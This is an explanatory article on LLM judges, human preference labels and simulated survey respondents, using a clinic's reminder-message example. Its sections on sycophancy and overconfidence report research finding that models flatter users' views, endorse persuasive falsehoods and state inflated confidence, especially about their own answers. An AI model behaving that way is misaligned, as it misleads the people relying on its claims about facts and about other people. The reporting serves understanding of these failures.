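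Galatolo and Beloucif found an even larger contrast when they asked Qwen 3 14B, a model from Alibaba, to choose between answers from existing datasets. It matched 89.9% of the labels in Nectar and 71.2% of those in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had supplied the labels. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, which people had labeled, it matched 47.2%, slightly worse than a coin toss. That figure probably exaggerates how poorly the model predicts human choices, because Anthropic's raters often disagreed, and some judged helpfulness while others judged harmlessness. But a developer who tested the model only on Nectar might easily conclude that it predicts human choices nine times out of ten.

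### Spreading a few human labels

Galatolo and Beloucif's own method starts from human judgments and uses a model to extend them. As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded a model's activations for the chosen and rejected answers in 500 labelled pairs, then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones. The probe labelled up to 50,000 more pairs, and they trained the model on these labels.

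On Anthropic's data, the probe's choice matched the human rater's 57% to 62% of the time, not far below the 63% agreement between people. With the same 500 human labels, models trained on the probe's labels did better in four of five cases than models trained directly on the 500 pairs, although one of those four differences was tiny. The largest model won 47% of comparisons and lost 29%, with the rest tied.

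The researchers then gave the direct method more human labels. It overtook the probe somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, so by this measure, using the probe made 500 human labels as useful as at least 1,000. They consider this estimate cautious because it came from the training method most affected by wrong labels. With a less sensitive method, training on the probe's labels sometimes worked as well as training on all 50,000 original labels.

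Most of these results depend on another judge model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to decide which trained model gave better answers. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with their warning that judges have their own preferences. Four people also compared 250 pairs of answers and found the same general pattern, which is reassuring, though the check was small.

The method could help a clinic that can reach a few hundred patients but not thousands. It makes better use of those patients' judgments but doesn't add new ones. If the two options in each of the 500 labelled pairs never differ in whether they use a first name, the 50,000 new labels will contain guesses about first names that no patient's choice supports. Those guesses would be as hard to recognise in the file as a judge's.

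The study also gives a reason to be wary of using finished assistants as judges for less typical groups. In PRISM, whose participants came from many countries, a pretrained model's activations separated the answers people chose from those they rejected. In the finished version of the model, this separation was much smaller or absent. The researchers infer that finished models are poor judges for people whose preferences differ from those in the models' training. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the models' activations rather than their judgments.

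### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

If the company only wants an average, such as how often patients prefer the formal draft, it can measure the judge's error and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general way to do this and to calculate the remaining uncertainty.

Suppose draft A is always the formal one, and the judge picks it in 70% of 10,000 pairs. The company also has 200 randomly chosen pairs that patients have rated. On these, the judge picks A 69% of the time and the patients pick it 58% of the time, so the judge overstates the preference for A by 11 percentage points. The corrected estimate is:

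70% − (69% − 58%) = 59%

To find the standard error, count A as 1 and B as 0, and subtract the patient's choice from the judge's choice for each of the 200 pairs. The result is 1 if only the judge chose A, −1 if only the patient did, and 0 if they agreed. The formula is:

standard error = √(variance of the differences / 200 + variance of the judge's choices / 10,000)

The percentages given so far don't determine the first variance, because it depends on how often the judge and the patients disagree. Suppose they disagree on 62 of the 200 pairs, or 31%, which is close to GPT-5.2's rate on the Arena votes. The judge alone chose A in 42 of these pairs and the patient alone in 20, which gives the difference of 22 pairs, or 11 points. The variance of the differences is 0.31 − 0.11² ≈ 0.298, and the variance of the judge's choices is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. So:

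standard error = √(0.298/200 + 0.21/10,000) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points

The 95% range for the share of patients who prefer A is therefore about 51% to 67%. Without the correction, the company would have reported 70%, with a margin of error of less than one point. That figure looks precise because there are so many machine labels, but it is probably about 11 points too high.

In this example, the corrected estimate is slightly less precise than one that ignores the judge. Using only the 200 patient ratings, the company would have estimated 58% with a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 3.9 after the correction. Subtracting the judge's error adds noise, and this judge isn't accurate enough to offset it.

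*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by adjusting the judge's weight. A weight of 0 uses only the human ratings, and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. The best weight here is about 0.37, which gives an estimate of 58.4% with a standard error of 3.3 points. The next table shows how the result changes if the judge and the patients disagree less often, with the other percentages unchanged.

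| Pairs on which judge and patients disagree | Error, patients only | Error, full correction | Error, best weight | Equivalent number of patient ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.5 points | 2.7 points | 2.5 points | 385 |
| 25% | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 3.1 points | 259 |
| 31% | 3.5 points | 3.9 points | 3.3 points | 227 |

In the last row, 10,000 machine judgments are worth about 27 extra patient ratings.

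#### How many human labels a judge can save

More machine labels would barely improve these figures. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example with 31% disagreement, *ρ* is about 0.35, so the limit is 1.14 even with a billion machine labels. The proof covers unbiased estimates of an average from yes-or-no judgments, with the human-rated items picked at random and no model of how the judge's errors depend on the question.

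Their best-known result concerns judges that grade a model at least as good as themselves. If the judge agrees with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gets a good verdict, it can at most double the effective number of human labels. For example, a judge that agrees with people on about 75% of comparisons meets this condition if the model wins 80% of them. The clinic example doesn't meet it, since the judge agrees with patients on 69% of pairs and the formal draft wins only 58%. The limit from the correlation applies instead, and in this case it is stricter.

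Dorner and colleagues tested GPT-4 as the judge of six chatbots and found that the best possible gain sometimes came close to a factor of two but never reached it. Larger gains are possible when judging is much easier than the task, or when a strong judge grades a much weaker model. On a multiple-choice test with yes-or-no scoring, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

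High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the need for human labels either. Suppose patients prefer A in 95% of pairs, and a judge ignores the drafts and answers "A" at random 95% of the time. The judge will agree with patients on about 90% of pairs, and its average will be exactly right. But its verdicts contain no information about which pairs are the exceptions, so their correlation with patients' preferences is zero and the judge saves no human labels. The company couldn't just rely on the judge's average, because it would need patient ratings to know that the average was right.

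Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, extend the method to websites like Chatbot Arena, which use earlier votes to decide which models people compare next. In simulations, their version cut evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision. They also prove that unless the judge is perfect, the website has to keep choosing some comparisons at random, however many machine labels it has.

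#### What the correction needs

The basic method assumes that the human-rated pairs come from the same population as the rest, and that the judge didn't learn from those ratings. If the 200 pairs are all about dental check-ups, they may be a poor guide to the judge's errors on reminders for cancer screening. The standard error also assumes that the ratings are independent. If ten patients rated 20 pairs each, each patient's tastes would affect 20 ratings, and the true uncertainty would probably be larger than 3.9 points.

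The correction changes the average but not the individual labels. The company would know that its judge chose the formal draft about 11 points too often, but not which of the 10,000 rows were wrong. A preference model trained on those rows would still learn the judge's bias toward formal drafts.

The ratings must also come from the people the claim is about. If contractors under 35 rated the 200 pairs, the corrected 59% would estimate what contractors under 35 prefer.

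## How preference training affects what a model says about people

Even perfect labels from the clinic's own patients would only record which reminders they prefer. Training also shapes how the assistant answers when the manager asks what older Estonians like, because raters and preference models score statements about people as they score any other text. How well a preference model ranks the two drafts therefore doesn't determine whether the assistant trained on it makes things up about patients or admits that it doesn't know.

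Preference training could encourage fabricated claims by rewarding answers that sound confident. It could also teach a model which answers score well, which the model then reports as what people like. Or it could narrow the model's answers towards the majority view, so that it describes people as agreeing when they are divided. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a base model, which has only had pretraining, with its finished version. The post-training in between usually includes example answers as well as preference scores, so these comparisons rarely show which caused a change.

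### Rewards for sounding sure

The early evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a reply was more likely to be preferred over another if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a persuasive falsehood that agreed with the user over a correct reply. Adjusting answers to raise their preference scores sometimes made them less truthful, but it also made some kinds of sycophancy rarer. The model they tracked through training was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

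Newer work makes the case against human raters look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded replies in Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and Community Alignment. The replies people preferred were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Sycophancy also can't explain why a model invents an answer to a neutral question.

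Overconfidence is more relevant to such questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The post-trained versions, used in their normal chat format, answered about five percentage points more questions correctly. But the average gap between the probabilities they gave and how often the answers were correct rose from about 6 points to 22. Most of the increase came from post-training, and the rest came from the chat format.

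The researchers then presented the same answers either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. The models' confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. When each of the four options appeared as the model's own answer, the models' confidence in them added up to between 198% and 315%, even though only one could be right. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency. A manager who replies "How sure are you?" to a claim about patients may therefore get an inflated figure, and might get a more cautious one by pasting the claim into a new message. This is an extrapolation, because all the test questions had correct answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens with subjective questions.

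The paper's experiment doesn't separate the effect of preference scores from that of the rest of post-training. The paper cites earlier research in which preference models often favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct, which is a plausible way for the problem to start.

Overconfidence is also worst where a model knows least. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models, which had an average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. One task, which resembles making a claim about a person, gave a model someone's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess their age at death and say how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years of the true age.

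| Allowed error | Average confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34% | 10% |
| 20 years | 81% | 92% |

A question about the tastes of a little-studied group is probably closer to the first row. But models built to reason step by step did much better across the whole lifespan test. Their average confidence was 53.5%, against a true probability of 54.2%, while the other models' average confidence was 66.5%, against a true probability of 52.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have raised models' confidence, but they tested only finished models, so this is a conjecture.

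### Reporting high scores as popular tastes

Suppose training has rewarded an assistant for formal messages. When the manager asks which draft patients would prefer, the assistant names the one closest to what it would write itself, and so presents the style it was rewarded for as a preference of older Estonians. If the reward came from 40 contractors, the assistant would be giving the manager those contractors' tastes as a fact about people in Tartu.

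The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 everyday statements and whether most people would. The two answers matched about 90% of the time. The models may have used the same information for both, but a well-informed model would also give matching answers to many of these statements. Most people do agree, for example, that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic. Models can also distinguish between the two questions. Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly said that most people would agree with it.

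In an older experiment, *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) told four models to play college students, assigned them one of two choices in a story, and asked how many people would choose the same. In one story, students vote on whether to write a paper alone or in a group. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would prefer to work alone when that was its assigned choice, and 40% when it wasn't. GPT-4 estimated about 60% either way. Each model, including GPT-4, shifted its estimates towards its assigned choice in three of the four stories.

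So a model's claim about what the public likes can depend on a choice the model supposedly made, even though that choice is no evidence about the public. But in this experiment, the choice came from the prompt. Showing that rewards have the same effect would take something like training two copies of a model to prefer opposite styles, then asking both what people like.

### Preference collapse

There is a mathematical reason to expect narrower answers. If reinforcement learning strikes the best possible balance between high preference scores and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, each answer gets a probability proportional to

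P₀(answer) × e^(*r*/*β*)

where P₀ is the starting model's probability of writing the answer, *r* is the preference score and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the assistant has only the clinic's two drafts to choose from, and that a Bradley-Terry preference model has learned exactly how patients divide. Then

odds of writing the formal draft = starting odds × (share who prefer formal ÷ share who prefer chatty)^(1/*β*)

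If *β* is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either draft, the assistant writes each draft in proportion to the share of patients who prefer it. If 60% prefer the formal draft, it writes that draft 60% of the time. But *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that developers typically set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the patients' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

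| Patients who prefer the formal draft | Written formally, *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 70% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the minority's preference practically disappears, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They stress that the starting model can also cause a mismatch. If it writes the formal draft 20% of the time and *β* is 1, the trained assistant will write it 27% of the time, even though 60% of patients prefer it. This happens even with a perfect preference model. Developers often stop training before it reaches the theoretical optimum, which weakens the effect without removing its cause.

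The formula also suggests how using few raters could make things worse. Suppose patients are evenly divided and 40 randomly chosen ones compare the drafts. There is about a 27% chance that at least 24 of them will pick the same draft. The preference model would then learn a majority of 60% or more that doesn't exist among patients, and training with *β* at 0.1 would turn it into at least 98%. With 4,000 raters, the result would usually be within one point of an even split, which the same training would turn into a majority of 60% at most.

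Writing formal reminders 98% of the time is different from telling the manager that 98% of patients want them. The formula applies to statements about people only if raters or preference models favour some statements over others. If 60% of raters preferred the reply "Older people like formal reminders" to "Older people are divided on this", a model trained with *β* at 0.1 would almost always give the first reply. Experiments are needed to test whether real training has this effect.

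#### Tests on finished models

Concern about this effect began with opinion surveys. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared the American public's answers with those of nine early models, some of them tuned with human feedback. Xiao and colleagues report that the paper found models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers to surveys and behavioural experiments. It compared 13 base models with their finished versions on how well each predicted the share of a population that chose each answer. A score of 100 meant a perfect prediction, and 0 meant a prediction no better than giving every option an equal share. Where people mostly agreed, the finished versions scored up to 40 points higher. This advantage shrank as opinion became more divided, and the base models did better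 on the most divided questions. On a question with two options, the base and finished versions would score equally at a split of about 76% to 24%.

This fits the idea that post-training makes models better at describing consensus and worse at describing disagreement. The researchers estimated that narrower answers lost the models about 1.7 points on average, while other effects of post-training, probably including better instruction-following, gained them about 6.5. The post-trained models stated percentages in words, which makes their predictions explicit claims about people. For the base models, the researchers read the probabilities directly, so part of the difference between the two could come from the method of asking.

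*Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models with people on cultural norms. Qwen models often picked the majority's choice but were the worst at matching the actual share of people who chose each answer in judgments of norms. Checking only whether a model names the most popular answer would miss such errors. The study doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Two large studies from 2026 looked at behaviour instead of opinions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used data from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and found that base models predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 across successive generations of Qwen's instruction-tuned models. Narrowing can't be the whole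 explanation, because a model that had only become more certain would still pick the most likely response as accurately as before, and the post-trained models didn't.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) offers another explanation. The study had 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its aligned version, predict 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The aligned versions still lost 105 of 108 comparisons when the models were told to predict what a human would do. But they did better than the base models on one-round games and simple lotteries, where people's choices are closer to the theoretical ideal.

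The researchers conclude that post-training shifts predictions towards behaviour people approve of, while real players also bluff and retaliate. A similar shift in claims about preferences would make people sound too reasonable. For example, an assistant might tell the clinic that patients appreciate a careful explanation of the check-up, because a sensible patient would, when many just want the date. Both studies measured the probabilities that models gave to people's choices, but neither tested what the models would tell a user about people's preferences.

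### Training that rewards accuracy and abstention

Post-training can also make models more careful, depending on what it rewards. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5-mini was more cautious than o4-mini, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested rewards directly by giving models some credit during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

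Instructions alone may not be enough to make a model abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models, telling them how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and letting them abstain. The models almost never abstained, and raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 barely changed that or how often they were wrong. The paper's explanation is that neither of the usual kinds of reinforcement learning teaches abstention. Training on human preferences can treat it as unhelpful, and training on checkable tasks often rewards it no more than a wrong answer.

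These experiments used questions with correct answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes TruthRL, a method that gives separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors, and uses another model to classify each response. A developer could apply the method to preferences that good surveys have measured. No survey covers the clinic's question, so the developer would have to hope that the habit of abstaining carried over from surveyed groups to others.

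Training can also teach a model to describe disagreement. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on how 22 groups of Americans had divided over 3,229 survey questions. The training penalised a model for giving a low probability to an answer that many people had chosen, and so for describing a divided group as agreed. The trained models' predictions were 32% to 46% closer to the real answers than those of the best alternatives. On one test, the largest model's average distance from the real answers fell from 0.138 to 0.094, compared with a distance of about 0.031 between two samples of real people. The improvement extended to groups and surveys not in the training data, but all of them were American.

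Developers can also change the penalty that leads to preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues replaced part of it with a reward for varied answers, which in theory makes the assistant's output match the preference model's probabilities. In two small models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. A first version made one of the models write unnatural text, so they applied the full change only to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability. Because the method matches the assistant to the preference model, it can't correct errors that the preference model learned from a small or unusual group of raters.

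### Varying the number of raters

The idea that models trained with fewer human raters invent more claims about human preferences is an inference from these separate results. A direct test would have to vary the number of raters, keep the rest of the training the same and count each model's unsupported claims.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) comes closer than most studies because it controls exactly who the raters are. Of its 60 simulated raters, 20 prefer concise answers, 20 prefer detailed ones and 20 prefer technical, formal ones. Each judged 15 to 18 prompts, and raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The study examines what happens when training averages conflicting tastes into one score. Because every group has 20 raters, it can't show how changing the number of raters would affect the results.

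Comparing assistants already on the market wouldn't settle the question either. Newer models often learn from many more people than InstructGPT did, but developers have also changed the pretraining data, the size of the models and the rewards for admitting ignorance. If a newer assistant invents fewer preferences, any of these changes could be the reason.

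## How accurate models are about people with much and with little data

Researchers can also use surveys to test whether scarce data leads models to make things up about people. They ask a model what a group thinks, then compare its answer with what people in that group said. If scarcity matters, models should be more accurate about the people and questions that pollsters cover heavily than about others. The comparisons also test the premise that a model can't infer preferences missing from its training data. Most of them concern opinions and values, so they are only indirect evidence about which reminder older Estonians would like.

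### Evidence that models can infer preferences

The idea of using a language model in place of survey respondents goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), which prompted GPT-3 with descriptions of Americans. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, credit it with showing that such prompts can reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT 3.5 play people with given characteristics and rate social and political groups. The average ratings matched those of real people, but the effects of the characteristics on the ratings did not.

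Consumer research has produced a more favourable result. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent* (Maier and colleagues, 2025), the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive had models react in words to personal care products, then converted the words into ratings. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method reached 90% of human test-retest reliability. The researchers calculated this figure by taking the correlation between the products' average synthetic and human ratings, then dividing it by the correlation expected between two groups of people. If two human panels' averages had a correlation of 0.80, for example, 90% of that would be 0.72. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the method predicted 90% of people's choices. Both organisations stand to gain from cheaper consumer research. Models should also do well in this setting because shoppers write a great deal about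 toothpaste online.

The best evidence on current models comes from *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers asked each model what percentage of a population had chosen each answer, then calculated how many randomly chosen people a poll would need to give an equally accurate estimate. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the models were as accurate as polls of between 7 and 49 people, with Claude Fable 5.2 the most accurate. Leaving out questions that pollsters repeat regularly barely changed Claude Fable 5.2's result. If the public splits 60 to 40, a poll of 49 people is typically off by about seven percentage points, and a poll of seven people by about 19.

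The models contribute information that simpler methods lack. On a set of weekly American polls, a conventional statistical model that used the wording of the questions and real survey data was worth nine people. Adding Claude Fable 5.2's predictions raised this to 34.

Bang and colleagues also tested 12 models on Community Alignment, the dataset of chatbot replies that Zhang and colleagues built. For 130 prompts, the models predicted what share of human raters would choose each of four replies. Their predictions were about as accurate as estimates based on 5 to 14 raters. Choosing among replies is close to the kind of judgment that developers collect for training. However, the dataset has been public since 2025, so some models may have learned from it.

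Models can infer some preferences without being given them, at least as averages, but an estimate about as accurate as a small poll is too imprecise to support a figure such as 73%.

### Predicting what one person would answer

A model can get averages right even if it predicts individuals poorly. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues tested this with real answers to 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Each of four models received a respondent's characteristics, such as age, sex and education, and either picked an answer or gave a probability for each option. The test used about 100 respondents per question.

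The researchers compared the models with a lookup table. For any combination of characteristics, the lookup table gives the most common answer among real people who share them, or among a broader group if too few people do. They built it from half the respondents and tested it on the other half. The next table shows how often each method gave a person's exact answer.

| Method | US, one answer | US, probabilities | 63 countries, one answer | 63 countries, probabilities |
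|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 50.9% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 59% | 38.8% | 39% to 40% |

On American attitudes, the models at best tied with the lookup table. A standard regression using the same characteristics did better than either, at 62.2%. On values across 63 countries, every model scored 11 to 22 points below the table. These figures count only usable answers, which makes the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, look better than it was. When it had to give probabilities, 85% of its replies on the world survey were unusable.

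Counting only exact matches overstates the gap on the world survey, because many of its questions use ten-point scales and a guess of 7 counts as wrong if the person answered 8. When the researchers measured distance instead, the models were only slightly worse than the lookup table. Llama 3.3 70B was off by an average of 1.83 scale points, compared with 1.74 for the table.

The lookup table also contains many people's real answers to the same question, which the clinic's manager doesn't have. The result shows that these models add little about an individual once a good survey exists, but it leaves open whether they are useful without one. The models also had to answer without explaining their reasoning, and newer models might do better.

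The same models did much better on averages. When they gave probabilities for the American questions, their overall distributions of answers were close to the real ones. A company that checked only these distributions could easily conclude that the simulated people were realistic.

#### Adding personal information

A digital twin is a language model that uses detailed information about one real person to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, compared twins with the people they represented in 19 studies. Although the twins drew on each person's earlier answers to hundreds of questions, their answers correlated with the person's at only about 0.2 on average.

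*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) suggests that simulated people give answers more typical of their groups than real members do. The researchers estimated the average answer to expect from people with a given set of characteristics. Real people's answers had a correlation of 0.44 with that estimate, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini's. The two models' answers had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular people they were meant to imitate.

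No method could reach a correlation of 1, because people don't always repeat their answers. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of the field, points out that accuracy figures without a human retest mix the model's errors with people's inconsistency. But inconsistency can't explain why the models' answers were closer to the group average than people's own answers were.

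#### Choosing between designs

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) comes closer to the clinic's question. It collected 29 tests in which organisations had asked people to pick their favourite of several visual designs, including app screens, notifications and pieces of writing. The tests had 2,073 participants and 78 tasks. OpenAI's GPT 4.1 received the same designs and a description of the audience, then simulated the participants' choices.

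The simulated participants' favourite design matched the real participants' favourite in 53% of tasks with GPT 4.1 and 65% with the newer GPT 5.2. Guessing would match half the time when a task had two designs and less often when it had more. The researchers conclude that changing the model made no significant difference, but 78 tasks are too few to rule out a real improvement of this size.

The simulated participants also divided more evenly than real ones, who more often had a clear favourite. This is the opposite of preference collapse. GPT 4.1 wrote answers for 20 varied people at a time, which may have contributed to the more even split. In other tasks, real participants were evenly divided, but every simulated participant chose the same design.

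All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, a company that provides a platform for testing designs with real people. The company has an interest in showing that simulations fail, but the tests and human data came from its customers' real projects, and few other studies have compared so many practical design choices.

### Exaggerated and flattened differences between groups

The clinic's manager wants to know how older Estonians differ from other people, so errors in group differences matter more here than errors in the national average. Researchers disagree about whether models exaggerate or understate the differences between groups.

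Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerate how much people's characteristics explain their answers. They measured the share of variation in answers that a characteristic explains, from 0% if it is irrelevant to 100% if it fully determines the answer. Political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in a model's answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% and 60% to 69%. These are extreme cases, and the typical exaggeration was between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model and the format.

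Part of this exaggeration can arise because a model always gives its most likely answer. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals trust banks, and the two groups are the same size. Political views then explain 1% of the variation in trust. A model that has learned these percentages perfectly, but must give one answer per person, will say that every conservative trusts banks and no liberal does, so political views will explain all of the variation in its answers. But the exaggeration also appeared when models gave probabilities, so the answer format can't be the whole cause.

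Simulated respondents could seriously mislead anyone choosing which group to target. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, it identified the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. On a question about whether the government should provide for people, the gap between education levels was less than five percentage points among real respondents and 74 points among simulated ones.

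These comparisons may overstate the problem, because the researchers calculated the real gaps from full surveys but the simulated gaps from about 100 people per question. Chance differences between small groups make the widest gap look wider. But with 100 people split into seven political groups, chance alone would make group membership account for only about 6% of the variation, which is too little to produce a figure like 67%.

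Other studies found that models make groups look more alike than they are. *Necessary for What?* (2026) concludes that models do this even when they are given each respondent's demographic record. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but reduced or reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply for religious and ethnic groups.

One researcher could report that a model makes two groups too similar, another that it treats identity as too important, and both could be right about the same answers. Suppose two groups of equal size have real averages of 3.5 and 2.5 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group. Group membership then explains 15% of the variation. If the model gives averages of 3.3 and 2.7, it has shrunk the gap by 40%. But if its answers also have a standard deviation of only 0.3 within each group, group membership explains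 50% of their variation.

#### Differences assigned to the wrong groups

A model can also get the amount of difference between people right but assign the differences to the wrong people. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) tested several open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. They divided people in the World Values Survey into as many as 687 groups by country, age, sex and other characteristics. A typical model scored 0.83 out of 1 for how close its answers were to each group's. But it scored only about 0.06 for how well it reproduced which groups resembled one another, where 0 means no relationship to the real pattern. Narrow groups contain few respondents, so noise in the survey may have lowered the second score somewhat.

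*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) reported a similar problem with three leading models. It compared their answers for groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. Depending on the topic, the models shrank or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions, they erased differences in access to services while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race.

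This result suggests that if the clinic had a survey of all Estonian adults, the survey's average might be a better guide to patients over 70 than a model's claim about them. It doesn't show that using a model is worse than having no survey, since the average itself requires a survey.

Bang and colleagues found that the strongest models can estimate a group's views better than the overall average does. Across 20 groups of Americans, the overall result was as accurate as asking 15 members of the group, and the GPT and Claude models were as accurate as asking 6 to 27. The groups included supporters of different parties and candidates, whose views differ a lot from the average. For men and women, who differ much less, the overall result was as accurate as asking 179 people, and the best model was only as accurate as asking 34. Ratto's test didn't include parties, which may explain much of the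 apparent conflict. A model is most likely to help when a group's views are distinctive, and its guesses about small differences can easily make an estimate worse.

Models described groups much more accurately when the prompt included the overall result. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were then as accurate as those from a sample of 163 group members, compared with 27 without it. Many of the model's errors about a group were also errors about the whole population, so correcting the overall figure removed both. This suggests that current models may misjudge a group's level of support more than how the group compares with others.

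### Questions and people with little data

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a study from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a simulation called THESEUS was more accurate on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones. It came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people planned to vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

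Verasight has a commercial reason to emphasise failures, and 12.8 points was the largest error, not the average. But independent results show a similar pattern. The best model in Bang and colleagues' test was as informative as 75 people on questions that appeared in more than one of the weekly polls, but only as informative as 28 on questions that appeared once. People's answers to repeated questions change slowly, so a model can do well on them by recalling old results. Its accuracy about presidential approval is therefore weak evidence that it can work out what people think about something new.

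Even on heavily polled subjects, simulations can add little to real polls. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared the two in 14 races. The simulations typically missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed by 6.4.

#### Countries with fewer surveys and less text

Accuracy also varies by country. The next table shows how many people two current models were worth in Bang and colleagues' test of older surveys. The equal-shares column shows the worth of a guess that gives every option the same percentage. The last two columns divide each model's figure by the equal-shares figure, which shows how many times smaller the model's average squared error was than the guess's.

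| Survey | Equal shares | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gain, GPT-6 Astra | Gain, Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (United States) | 3.0 | 38 | 79 | 12.7 | 26.3 |
| European Social Survey | 7.3 | 36 | 45 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ISSP (many countries) | 5.1 | 25 | 27 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Afrobarometer | 3.5 | 16 | 17 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| GlobalOpinionQA (many countries) | 3.5 | 12 | 13 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
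| Latinobarómetro | 5.5 | 17 | 17 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

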